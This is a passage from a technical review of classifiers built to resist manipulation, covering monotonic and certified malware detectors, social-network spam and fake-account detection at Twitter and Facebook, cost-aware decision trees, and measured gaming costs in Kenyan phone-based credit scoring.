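| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, no negative weights | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

Detection fell by 8 to 10 points, close to the loss Incer and colleagues found. The two results are not directly comparable, because the published precision figures imply that both versions of MalConv wrongly flagged roughly 9% of harmless files, a much higher rate than would be acceptable in an antivirus product.

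The same remedy worked on spam, but with a greater loss of accuracy. Before the change, adding four words to each message got all the spam in the TREC 2007 collection past a linear filter. Without negative weights, the filter was immune to added words, but its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.6%. Judging by its precision and detection rate, it wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine mail, compared with well under 1% before. The guarantee also covers less of what spammers would do, since they can reword a message as well as add to it.

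### When adding something lowers a feature

Some files (0.6%) evaded the restricted version of MalConv, though in theory none should have. Fleshman and colleagues traced this to the filler that MalConv adds to bring every file up to a fixed length. The network had learned to count filler as slight evidence of malware, probably because malicious files tended to be smaller. Adding material to a file left less room for filler, so the attacker reduced this evidence without removing anything from the program.

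*Mal2GCN* (2021) notes that later studies found this version of MalConv vulnerable to added content. The paper describes a detector that reads a map of a program's functions instead of its raw bytes. Restricting only one of the detector's two parts to non-negative weights did not make it robust, but restricting both did. Herzog and colleagues found the same with a neural network for Android apps. When they restricted only the final layer, F1 dropped from 37.5% to 17.5% and attackers still evaded the detector every time. Restricting every layer stopped evasion by addition but reduced F1 to 13.1%.

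*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives the general rule that a detector is robust to a set of changes if those changes can never lower any feature and the classifier is monotonic. It also proves the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. Many common features break the first condition. For instance, adding other text to a program lowers the share of its text made up of a certain character.

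An experiment on Windows programs compares EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, with 40 features chosen because they are hard to lower. "Withstood" is the share of 200 detected malicious programs that none of eight automated attacks managed to disguise.

| Features | AUC, ordinary trees | Withstood | AUC, monotonic trees | Withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
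| 40 chosen features | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 100% |

With EMBER, the monotonic constraint lowered accuracy and gave no protection. With the chosen features, the ordinary trees already withstood nearly every attack, and the constraint stopped the rest but lowered AUC by 16 points. This small gain in protection may understate the constraint's value, because each attack had only 60 seconds per program. The ordinary trees might do much worse against an attacker with more time, while the monotonic ones would still resist as long as the attacker could not lower the feature values.

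The same paper tested two ways to find suitable features automatically, using about 1,000 examples of altered malware. The first dropped every feature that the alterations had lowered. The resulting detector had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood every attack without a monotonic constraint. The second, a more elaborate method called ERDALT, learns combinations of features that attacks do not lower. For example, if attackers can swap one system function for another, ERDALT can count the two together, much as Li and Vorobeychik merged interchangeable words. It had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood 96% of attacks. Both methods depend on the examples covering what attackers will do.

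### Running both kinds of detector together

Incer and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier with a monotonic one in a detector that flags a program if either classifier does. A false alarm from either classifier is a false alarm for the whole detector, so they raised the threshold at which each one flags a program above what it would be alone. The figures below are averages over the five test dates.

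| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotonic | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Combined | 75.2% | 1.0% |
| Monotonic part of the combined detector | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Without an attack, the combined detector did as well as the ordinary one. Under attack, it would still catch at least the 56% of malware that its monotonic part detects, if attackers make only the changes Incer and colleagues considered easy. Its guaranteed detection rate is about 6 percentage points lower than that of the monotonic classifier alone, but its detection rate is 13 points higher when nobody is trying to evade it.

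As an alternative, Fleshman and colleagues suggested using an ordinary model until there are signs of an attack, then switching to a restricted one. This avoids sharing the false positives between two models, but it fails if the attack goes unnoticed.

Inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus product in late 2018 and had three in use by 2019. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs them alongside those models and combines the results. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

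Microsoft's main example is malware with a valid digital signature. Some attackers pose as legitimate businesses to obtain signing certificates, and LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, was signed this way. An ordinary model may count the signature as evidence that a file is harmless, while Microsoft's monotonic models ignore it. Microsoft also said that these models were key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance, since added text cannot lower their scores.

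The figure of 200,000 devices shows that the monotonic model caught malware the other models missed. Any model that differs from the rest will do this to some extent, so the figure does not show how much of the malware was trying to evade detection. Microsoft did not publish false positive rates or the monotonic model's share of all blocked malware.

The guarantee also depends on how the classifiers' results are combined. If the system flags a file whenever either classifier does, the ordinary classifier can never override the monotonic one. Microsoft uses stacked ensembles, in which another model weighs the classifiers' outputs. Such a system keeps the guarantee only if a low score from an ordinary classifier cannot cancel a high score from a monotonic one.

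### Harmless programs that look suspicious

Harmless software often has features common in malware. Some developers pack their programs to protect the code from copying, and many installers and backup tools change a large number of files. An ordinary classifier can offset these signs with evidence that the program is legitimate, but a monotonic one can do so only with evidence that is hard to forge.

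Such evidence tends to favor established companies. Incer and colleagues gave credit only for signatures from companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data, and then checked the list by hand. A new developer cannot meet that standard, however honest they are. Their classifier most often used a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how many people had already run a program, followed by packing. A new, packed program from a small developer would therefore look suspicious by all three measures.

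Incer and colleagues did not report what kinds of harmless programs their classifier flagged, so the claim that small developers bear more of the false alarms is an inference. The results do show that when a designer holds the false positive rate at 1%, most of the harm falls on users, as undetected malware. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because security companies generally prefer missing some malware to blocking legitimate programs.

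Herzog and colleagues measured how often the conflict is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature that a malicious app has, a monotonic detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it cannot catch the malware without also flagging the harmless app. With the usual list of 10,000 features, this was true of 32% of the Android malware in their data. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector could use every feature.

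A detector therefore loses less performance by ignoring harmless evidence when it has a richer description of each program. MalSets, which uses every feature, lost 20.2% of its F1 score under the monotonic constraint, while monotonic trees like those of Incer and colleagues, limited to 10,000 features, lost 37.2%. Part of that difference comes from how the detectors combine features, since a version of MalSets limited to 10,000 features lost only 18.4%, although it started from a lower score.

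Vendors can also protect harmless programs by listing exact files that the detector should always allow. An attacker gains nothing by copying text from a listed program, because the altered malware is still a different file. Cylance's product was vulnerable because it could rate malware as safer for containing text from a trusted program.

### Certified detectors without monotonic scores

Monotonic models are one of several ways to get a mathematical guarantee. Another is randomized smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the file cannot reverse it. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies this to 2,381 features of Windows programs, training the classifier on randomly altered data. A related method divides each file into chunks, classifies each chunk and takes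 a vote.

These guarantees cover both additions and removals, but only up to a limited size. This is a serious restriction for malware because attackers can enlarge a file by megabytes.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows detectors, most of them certified by one of these voting methods. They trained every detector on the same programs from 2017 or earlier and scored each from 0 to 1 on accuracy, performance on programs from 2019 to 2022, robustness and speed. The overall score is the average of the four.

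| Detector | Accuracy (F1) | Later programs | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn with voting by fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The last of these was the best certified detector, but it was less robust in the test than the same network without certification. The comparison even favored certified detectors, because Ponte and colleagues attacked them only with files designed to fool other models. Certification helped some weaker networks, raising one network's score from 0.01 to 0.19, but none of these was nearly as robust as the decision trees.

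The robustness score covers attacks that add anything from a few bytes to several megabytes, so detectors that withstand large additions score higher. Monotonic detectors are designed to do this, but *EXE-Bench* does not include any.

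## Spam and fake accounts on social networks

People who run fake accounts control what their accounts say, but not how other people respond. Some designers have therefore built account classifiers around features that depend on other people. Malware authors face a different limit, since they cannot change the parts of a file that an attack needs.

### What an account's owner controls

An account's owner writes the profile, sets the posting rate and chooses whom to contact, but does not decide who accepts a friend request or how those friends behave. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) describe a Facebook detector that relies on this difference. They note that attackers can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send.

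A program can rewrite ten thousand profiles almost as easily as one. But making friends with real users takes separate work for each account, and an attacker who sends friend requests to strangers will have many rejected, which the platform can detect.

A feature that depends on other people is hard to forge only if those people are real and free to refuse. Follower counts don't meet this condition because an attacker can buy followers, who may also be fake accounts. *Die Free or Live Hard?* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2011) lists eight websites that sold Twitter followers for between half a cent and five cents each.

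Hijacked accounts are harder to detect because the attacker takes over an account's real friends, age and history, so its network features are genuine. A change in behavior may reveal the hijacker. In *SocialWatch*, Huang, Xie and colleagues looked for both hijacked and attacker-created accounts, using features of social activity and connections that they describe as hard to mimic.

### Twitter features ranked by how hard they are to evade

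Yang and colleagues collected about 485,000 Twitter accounts and identified 2,060 spammers who posted links to malware or phishing sites. They defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is what a spammer must spend in money, effort and time to evade the feature, and P(F) is the profit from the spamming. They did not put a number on every term. Instead, they used the formula to reason about 24 features, and rated 14 low, six medium and four high. The table gives some of their reasons.

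| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts with a link | Low | A program can add any number of harmless posts |
| Average follower count of the accounts it follows | Low | Following a few celebrities raises the average |
| Accounts it follows, divided by its followers | Medium | Spammers can buy followers |
| Share of the accounts it follows that follow it back | Medium | Many strangers will not follow back |
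| Account age | High | Owners cannot change the creation date, and old accounts are expensive |
| Clustering among its contacts | High | Spammers follow strangers, who rarely know each other |
| Accounts it follows, divided by their median follower count | High | About half of the accounts it follows would have to be popular |

Clustering is the share of possible links among an account's contacts that actually exist:

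clustering = 2e / [K(K − 1)]

where K is the number of contacts and e is the number of links among them. Ten contacts can form 45 pairs. If 18 of the pairs are linked, as might happen among colleagues, the score is 0.4. If only one pair is linked, it is 0.02. A spammer could raise the score by choosing victims who know each other, but this takes time and leaves fewer people to target.

Two features in the table, the average and the median follower count of the accounts a user follows, use the same information but have opposite ratings. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 people with 50 followers each, then adds ten celebrities with 10 million each. The average jumps from 50 to about 99,000, while the median stays at 50. Celebrities cannot easily refuse a follower, so a feature can depend on other people and still be easy to forge.

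The evidence behind some ratings is thin. The high rating for account age rests partly on a single bid of $1,550 for an account with more than 1,390 followers. The follower websites would have charged between $7 and $68 for that many followers, so the bidder was presumably paying for something besides followers, though not necessarily age. Yang and colleagues also rate the ratio of accounts followed to followers as medium, although they estimate that $50 would get around Twitter's limit on following more than 2,000 accounts.

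They then trained classifiers on 500 spammers and 5,000 accounts with no spam posts. They started with eight features from earlier work and added ten of their own, including three of the four features with a high rating.

| Learning method | Detection rate, 8 features | False positive rate | Detection rate, 18 features | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorate | 73.8% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.0% |
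| Random forest | 72.8% | 1.2% | 83.6% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 70.2% | 1.5% | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| Bayesian network | 64.4% | 4.0% | 78.4% | 2.3% |

Three earlier detectors caught between 51% and 73% of the spammers. The new features improved both rates, so robustness did not require giving up ordinary accuracy. But three of the ten features were rated low for robustness and four medium, and the paper does not separate their contributions.

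Yang and colleagues also did not simulate spammers who knew about the new features. Their evidence of past evasion is that the spammers missed by earlier detectors had follower and post counts similar to those of ordinary users. Some spammers were clearly buying followers, but a detector that uses follower counts will tend to miss spammers with ordinary counts whether or not they are trying to evade it.

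### How Facebook summarizes an account's neighbors

Deep Entity Classification (DEC) is Facebook's detector for abusive accounts that simpler checks have missed. It computes more than 20,000 numbers from the people, groups, devices, photos and network addresses connected to an account, and from whatever is connected to those.

For a numerical feature, DEC calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, variance and the 25th and 75th percentiles across the neighbors. For a categorical feature such as country, it calculates the number of distinct values, how evenly they are spread and the share of neighbors with the most common one.

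Suppose an account has five friends whose own accounts are 3, 3, 4, 5 and 900 days old. The mean age is 183 days and the maximum is 900, but the 75th percentile is only 5. One genuine friend greatly raises the mean and the maximum but doesn't hide that most of the friends are new. To make every summary statistic look normal, an attacker would need many genuine friends, and those friends' contacts would have to look normal too.

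DEC leaves out the account's own features. Xu and colleagues found that such features tended to dominate the model. In one experiment, a spam detector learned to rely on whether a user had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also evade the detector by putting the link inside a picture.

Xu and colleagues list account age among the features the owner controls, while Yang and colleagues rate it hard to forge. The difference is partly about what counts as forging, because an attacker cannot backdate an account but can create one and wait, or buy an old one.

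### Training in two stages

With so many features, DEC needs far more labelled examples than people can supply. For training, Facebook had 240,000 accounts labelled by human reviewers and more than 30 million approximate labels from user reports, simple rules and the signatures of known attacks. In a spot check, 90% to 95% of the approximate labels were correct.

The first stage uses the approximate labels to train a neural network to recognize four kinds of abuse: fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spam and scams. These share some signs, so learning to recognize one kind helps the network recognize the others. The network's last hidden layer reduces the 20,000 features to 32 numbers. The second stage trains a small set of decision trees on those 32 numbers, using only the human labels.

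Xu and colleagues compared three models on 30,000 abusive and 30,000 harmless accounts, all of which had passed Facebook's early checks. The last column shows the detection rate when 95% of flagged accounts are abusive.

| Model | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Account's own behavior | 0.81 | Never reached 95% |
| Neighbor features, one stage | 0.89 | 22% |
| Neighbor features, two stages | 0.90 | 50% |

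The second stage barely changed the AUC but more than doubled the detection rate, another case where AUC does not reflect the part of the curve that matters. The gap between the first two rows is not due only to neighbor features, because the behavioral model also had far fewer features and trained only on the human labels.

### What DEC achieved in use

Over one month, Facebook's reviewers labelled a random sample of 20,000 accounts every day. On average, 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Adding back the accounts that only DEC had caught raises the estimate to 5.2%, so DEC reduced the number of abusive accounts by about 27%. Facebook had earlier estimated the reduction at 20% (VentureBeat, 2019).

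The 27% is lower than the 50% in the laboratory test, probably because abusive accounts are much rarer in practice. If the test figures come directly from the evenly split sample, DEC wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless accounts. At that rate, with 5.2% of accounts abusive, only about half of the flagged accounts would be abusive. In live use, at least 97% of flagged accounts were always abusive, so Facebook must have set a much stricter threshold.

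DEC's performance held steady during the month. Attackers had adapted to earlier detection systems within hours, but Facebook reported no such cases in the more than two years between DEC's launch and the paper. This is better evidence of robustness than a simulated attack, but it comes from the company that built the detector, and attackers may have stayed away for other reasons.

Xu and colleagues also considered attackers who link their fake accounts to each other. They argue that a group of fake accounts with no outside friends would look suspicious, and that having outside friends would bring real people's data into the group's features. They did not test this argument with an attack.

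### Delay, computing and privacy

Xu and colleagues note in their conference slides that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. An account that new has no friends to examine, so a detector must rely almost entirely on the signals that attackers control most easily. DEC is also weak on older accounts with few connections, although these usually do less harm.

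Network features take a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues had to estimate clustering and a similar feature by sampling. DEC uses at most 50 neighbors per feature and picks a different random sample each time it checks an account, but it still uses 0.7% of Facebook's total processing capacity. According to Xu and colleagues, it saves more capacity than it uses by removing accounts that would otherwise use the site. DEC also reduced the human work needed to find abusive accounts by 15% to 20%.

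Xu and colleagues do not try to measure the loss of privacy, which is harder to measure. To classify one person, DEC may use hundreds of features from each of hundreds of neighbors, most of whom have done nothing to attract attention. The designers removed users' age, gender and country as direct features to avoid treating some groups unfairly, rather than to protect privacy.

An attacker could also befriend someone with a group of abusive accounts, in the hope that DEC will flag the victim because of these connections. Xu and colleagues think this would be difficult because DEC ignores unanswered and refused friend requests, so the victim would have to accept several. Anyone DEC flags can also ask for a human review.

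### Giving each feature a forging cost

DEC leaves out easily forged features. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) keep them but limit how much the classifier can depend on them. Some of the same researchers built the PDF detector that is guaranteed to withstand specific changes.

A decision tree sorts items by asking a series of questions, such as whether a feature is above 0.62. Training considers every feature and threshold and picks the split that best separates malicious items from harmless ones. In the cost-aware version, the designer first rates how hard each feature is to raise and to lower. The rating sets how far an attacker can move the feature, and training judges each split by its worst case:

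gain = s(I) − max s(I_L, I_R)

Here s measures how mixed a group is, I is the set of items that reach the question, and I_L and I_R are the groups on either side of the threshold. The maximum covers every way items near the threshold could cross it. With n such items there are 2ⁿ possibilities, so the program approximates the maximum by putting each item in turn on whichever side makes the split look worse.

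This example has the same structure as one in the paper, but its values are invented. Four harmless accounts have feature values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60, and two malicious ones have 0.64 and 0.90. The designer judges that the feature can rise by up to 0.05 and fall by up to 0.15.

| Flag accounts above | Correct, no attack | Correct, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.43 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

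Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.62, but the accounts at 0.60 and 0.64 can both cross it. Cost-aware training sets it at 0.43, which no account can cross, but this produces one false alarm. If forgery could move the feature by only 0.01, no account could cross 0.62 either, and both methods would set the threshold there.

In this version, both harmless and malicious accounts can change how they look to the classifier. That probably overstates the threat, since ordinary users have no reason to make themselves look like spammers.

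### What the cost ratings gained

Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 423,000 tweets containing links, 44% of them malicious. Of the 25 features, 21 describe the chain of web addresses and servers behind a link. Only four describe the account or its posts, and none describes its friends.

Each feature is rated negligible, low, medium or high for how hard it would be for spammers to increase it, and again for how hard it would be to decrease it. Removing hashtags is rated negligible, while posting many more tweets is rated medium because it attracts attention. Three features are rated high in one direction, including the geographical distance between the servers in a chain, which spammers would find hard to reduce because they use whatever machines they can get.

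The researchers then calculated the smallest total change in features an attacker who knew the detector would need to evade it. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and added up the changes, giving more weight to the harder ones. The table shows some of their detectors. "Equal limits" refers to an earlier training method that lets attackers change every feature by up to the same amount.

| Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Attacker's cost |
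|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, M1 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, M2 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, M6 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 0.104 |
| Equal limits of 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% | 0.080 |
| Equal limits of 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% | 0.156 |

The paper's main result is M2, which raised the attacker's cost 10.6 times, but M1 looks like the better choice because it raised the cost 9.9 times and lost much less detection. The costs appear to apply at each detector's normal threshold, so raising the threshold to get 1% false positives would probably also make evasion easier.

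Preparing for a stronger attacker did not always help. M5 has the same relative costs as M1 but allows every feature except the hardest ones to move four times as far. It wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless tweets, and the attacker's cost was only 0.034.

### When the cost ratings are wrong

The researchers assigned the ratings by their own judgment and used them both to train the detector and to calculate the attacker's effort shown in the table. A mistake in the ratings would therefore affect both the detector and the measure of its success.

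Chen and colleagues partly check the method by calculating the attacker's cost with four sets of weights. M2 and M6 each raised it by a factor of 7 to 11 under all four. The method therefore seems to tolerate errors in how much harder one category is than another. But all four sets sort features into the same categories, and three of them assume that an attacker can never make the changes rated high. The check does not show what would happen if one of those changes turned out to be easy.

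Equal limits need no ratings, and the looser of the two in the table produced the highest attacker's cost, but also six times as many false positives as M1. So the ratings helped mainly by reducing the accuracy lost for a given amount of protection. For example, M6 beat the tighter equal limits on every measure in the table.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a designer needs only a lower bound on an attacker's costs, not exact figures. A detector that is robust against an attacker with those costs is also robust against anyone who has to pay more. Underestimating a cost is therefore safe, although it can make the detector less accurate for no benefit. They measure costs in money and compare them with the attacker's potential gain. They found that a defense that treats all attacks as equally valuable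 can be weaker against attackers who spend more on the most profitable ones.

Even a sound lower bound can go out of date. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) analyzed a set of Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, in which 46% of human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of bots. A designer at the time could reasonably have rated the badge very hard to forge, but in late 2022 the platform, now called X, began selling verification. None of these studies measured forging costs experimentally, as one team did with phone users in Kenya.

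### Whether AI makes these features cheaper to forge

Language models have made an account's text very easy to forge. Katyal tested how much this matters on 2,432 accounts by comparing 12 text features with 24 features of an account's history and profile, such as its age and number of followers and posts.

| Features | AUC, original text | AUC, text made to look human | AUC, text features replaced |
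|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| History and profile | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The history features were unaffected because the simulated attacker never changed them. The test shows that a detector can work without text, but it does not show that the other features are hard to forge. The account owner fully controls several of them, including the username and whether the profile is complete, and Katyal acknowledges that attackers can buy old accounts. The simulation also altered the text with simple rules rather than a language model.

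Two other studies gave AI-run accounts social connections as well as generated text. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) describes EvoBot, which was trained to write text that would fool a detector that used both text and network links. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three network-based detectors still classified 80% to 89% of accounts correctly in a dataset of EvoBot and human accounts, where most of the bots had only one follower.

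Bu and colleagues then simulated 1,000 AI-run accounts whose follow network resembled a human one and mixed them with 1,000 real users. The same three detectors got 71% to 74% right, compared with 86% to 88% when the researchers left out the parts of their system that made the network look human. A text-based detector got 51%, about the same as guessing.

This is a substantial loss, and it shows that AI can easily forge the shape of a network. But the simulated accounts all belonged to the attacker and followed each other. The attacker did not have to persuade any real people to follow them, which should take most of the effort in forging a network. The detectors had also trained only on older accounts.

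AI may also make it easier for fake accounts to get their friend requests accepted. Tailored phishing e-mails already draw more clicks than generic ones, and tailored friend requests might work equally well. Testing detectors against real attackers of this kind is difficult because, according to Katyal, no public dataset of confirmed AI-run accounts with human-checked labels existed as of mid-2026.

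## Phone-based scoring in Kenya, where the cost of forging was measured

The people in this case are smartphone owners in Nairobi, not attackers, who changed how they used their phones because a scoring rule rewarded them for it. The case belongs here because researchers measured the cost of forging each feature experimentally, by paying people to change it, whereas Chen and colleagues assigned the costs of their Twitter features by judgment.

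The scoring rule gives each person a number instead of sorting people into two groups, and everyone wants a higher number. It is therefore also not quite a classifier, but its designer has the same problem as the designer of a spam filter.

### A model with one feature

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe a designer who wants to give each person a score y that matches some trait η. A lender, for example, might want the score to match how reliably someone repays. The designer cannot see η, only a feature x, and uses the rule

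y = βx + β₀

where β is the weight on the feature and β₀ is a constant. People know the rule and want a high score, so they raise the feature to

x = η + mβγ

Without gaming, x would equal η. The term mβγ is the amount of gaming, where γ is a person's ability to game the rule and m is how easy the feature is to manipulate in general. Doubling the weight β doubles the gaming, because each unit of x is then worth more.

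Gaming harms accuracy because people differ in γ, so a high x can mean either a high η or a talent for gaming. If everyone had the same γ, everyone's x would rise by the same amount, and the designer could subtract it.

The designer's loss is the average of (y − η)². Suppose that η and γ are uncorrelated, that η has a variance of 1, and that m² times the variance of γ is also 1. If the designer sets β₀ so that scores are right on average, the loss is

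(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part is the error from giving real differences in η too little weight. The second part is the error from gaming. It rises steeply with β because a larger β gives people more reason to game and also increases the weight on the feature they inflate.

Before any rule is in use, nobody games the feature and x equals η, so ordinary training gives the feature a weight of 1. Once people respond to this naive rule, its loss is 1.00, the same as if the designer had given everyone the average score.

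### Why retraining stops short of the best weight

A designer who notices the problem can collect new data and retrain. In this example, retraining on data collected under a weight of β gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and eventually settles at 0.68, where retraining no longer changes it. The loss there is 0.318.

The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with a loss of 0.289. The designer comes close to it during retraining, with a rule that has a weight of 0.61 and a loss of 0.291. But retraining on the data collected under that rule gives a weight of 0.73, so the designer replaces a nearly ideal rule with a worse one.

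Frankel and Kartik explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. Some of the loss comes from information that gaming has destroyed, which no rule could recover from the new data. The rest comes from not making the best use of the remaining information.

| Weight on the feature | Information destroyed | Information poorly used | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (feature ignored) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
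| 0.59 (best weight) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (where retraining settles) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive weight) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Retraining minimizes only the third column. It finds the weight that best fits people's existing behavior and doesn't account for how a lower weight would reduce gaming. The third column is at its minimum at 0.68, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost nothing to it. The same change immediately reduces gaming, which lowers the second column by more than the third rises.

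To stay at 0.59, the designer has to commit to using the feature less than the data seem to justify, because data collected under that rule suggest 0.74. A large search engine may be able to do this. A bank with many competitors probably can't, because it would lose business to those that used all the information in the current data.

In this example, retraining still achieves about 96% of the possible improvement over the naive rule. But if people with a high η tend to be poor at gaming, retraining can converge to a rule that is hardly better than ignoring the feature, even when a nearly perfect rule exists.

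The result also depends on what the designer wants to know. A college might value the ability to prepare for a test as well as the knowledge the test is meant to measure. If the college values that ability enough, the best weight is higher than the one that retraining reaches. The model includes only linear rules, and Frankel and Kartik (2020) note in slides on the same work that other rules can typically do better.

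### Many features with different costs

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, extend this approach to many features and turn it into a training method. Each person i has natural feature values zᵢ and pays a cost to move them to x:

cost = ½ (x − zᵢ)′ Cᵢ (x − zᵢ)

The diagonal entries of the forging cost matrix Cᵢ give the cost of changing each feature alone, and the off-diagonal entries show whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. With a single feature, a change of size d costs ½cd², so doubling the change quadruples the cost.

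A person who gains β for each unit of a feature will keep changing it until another unit costs more than it earns. For all the features together, this gives

xᵢ = zᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β

With a single feature, the change is simply β/c. The training method then chooses the constant α and the weights β that minimize the average of

[yᵢ − α − β′(zᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β)]²

where yᵢ is the correct score for person i. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a rule, minimizes the same expression without the term Cᵢ⁻¹β. The robust method therefore fits the rule to the behavior that the rule will cause, not to the behavior in the training data.

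The method lowers a feature's weight when people differ in how easily they can change the feature and those differences are unrelated to the correct score. If everyone finds the feature equally easy to change, however easy that is, the method keeps its weight and adjusts only the constant. If the people who deserve high scores find it easier to change, the method may even raise the weight.

Björkegren and colleagues invented an extreme example of this using decision trees. One feature has almost no predictive power before the rule is in use, but only the people the designer wants to select can change it with reasonable effort. An ordinary tree ignores that feature and classifies 18% of people correctly once they change their behavior in response to the rule. The robust tree uses it and classifies everyone correctly, because only the people it should select change the feature. A security designer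 could use this approach only if harmless users were willing to make an effort to identify themselves.

### A simulation in which retraining never settles

To compare training methods, Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features. The first was the best predictor, with a true weight of 3 against 0.1 for each of the others. It was also the easiest to change, at half the cost of the second and a quarter the cost of the third. Some people could change all the features at a tenth of the cost to others.

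| Rule | Loss on training data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Least squares, retrained once | 3.28 | 626 |
| Least squares, retrained twice | 0.27 | 4,332 |
| Robust, each person's costs known | 9.16 | 1.94 |
| Robust, only the spread of costs known | 7.00 | 3.38 |
| Robust, costs doubled and links between features ignored | 6.89 | 10.83 |

The robust rule's loss is more than 30 times higher than that of least squares on the training data, but about 2,000 times lower in use. The robust rule gives the first feature a weight of 0.50 instead of 3.04 and relies about as much on the second.

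Retraining fails here in a different way than it does in the one-feature model. The retrained rule gives the first feature almost no weight, so people stop changing it. The feature then predicts well again in the next round of data, and the next rule relies on it as heavily as before. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar cycle in simulated spam. After 1,000 rounds the rule was still alternating between losses of about 11,600 and 565. Training on the data from all earlier rounds reduced the swings, but the rule it eventually reached was still worse than the robust one.

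The size of these losses depends on the simulation's settings, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the robust method assumes. The last row is the most useful for a designer who has to guess at costs, because the robust rule did far better than any version of least squares even when the costs it used were wrong by a factor of two.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

In Kenya, many lenders decide whom to lend to by analyzing phone records. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Some borrowers game these systems. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a man who studied one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 from it in a day.

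The researchers worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to build an app that imitates the ones lenders use. It ran in the background on the phones of 1,557 volunteers for roughly 16 weeks and recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, battery level and which apps people used. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they offered weekly cash rewards instead.

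In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, so researchers could observe their natural behavior. In others, the app offered a reward for one randomly chosen feature at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. A few rates were negative, so people earned more by doing less. Because the offers were assigned at random, the payments probably caused any difference in behavior between the groups.

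Payment changed some features far more than others. Paying people one cent more per text led them to send about 24.5 more texts a week, while paying them one cent more per person called in working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. The number of texts sent was therefore 49 times as responsive to payment, although the smaller figure is so uncertain that the true ratio could be as low as 30 or well over 100.

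Changing one feature could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call them. The method can in principle account for such links, but the data were too noisy to measure most of them, so Björkegren and colleagues set them to zero.

### What the measured costs show

The next table lists some of the measured costs. The last column uses the cost formula to calculate the cost of adding 20 to the feature in a week.

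| Feature | Measured cost c, in cents | Cost of 20 more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | $0.07 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | $0.07 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | $0.96 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | $2.22 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | $12.08 |

Calls are harder to forge than texts, which cost less to send. Receiving calls is harder to forge than making them, but receiving texts is about as easy to forge as sending them. Friends who are happy to help can make a feature very easy to forge even when it depends on other people, which qualifies the idea behind Facebook's detector that such features are hard to forge. Getting texts from many different people is much harder because it takes many helpers.

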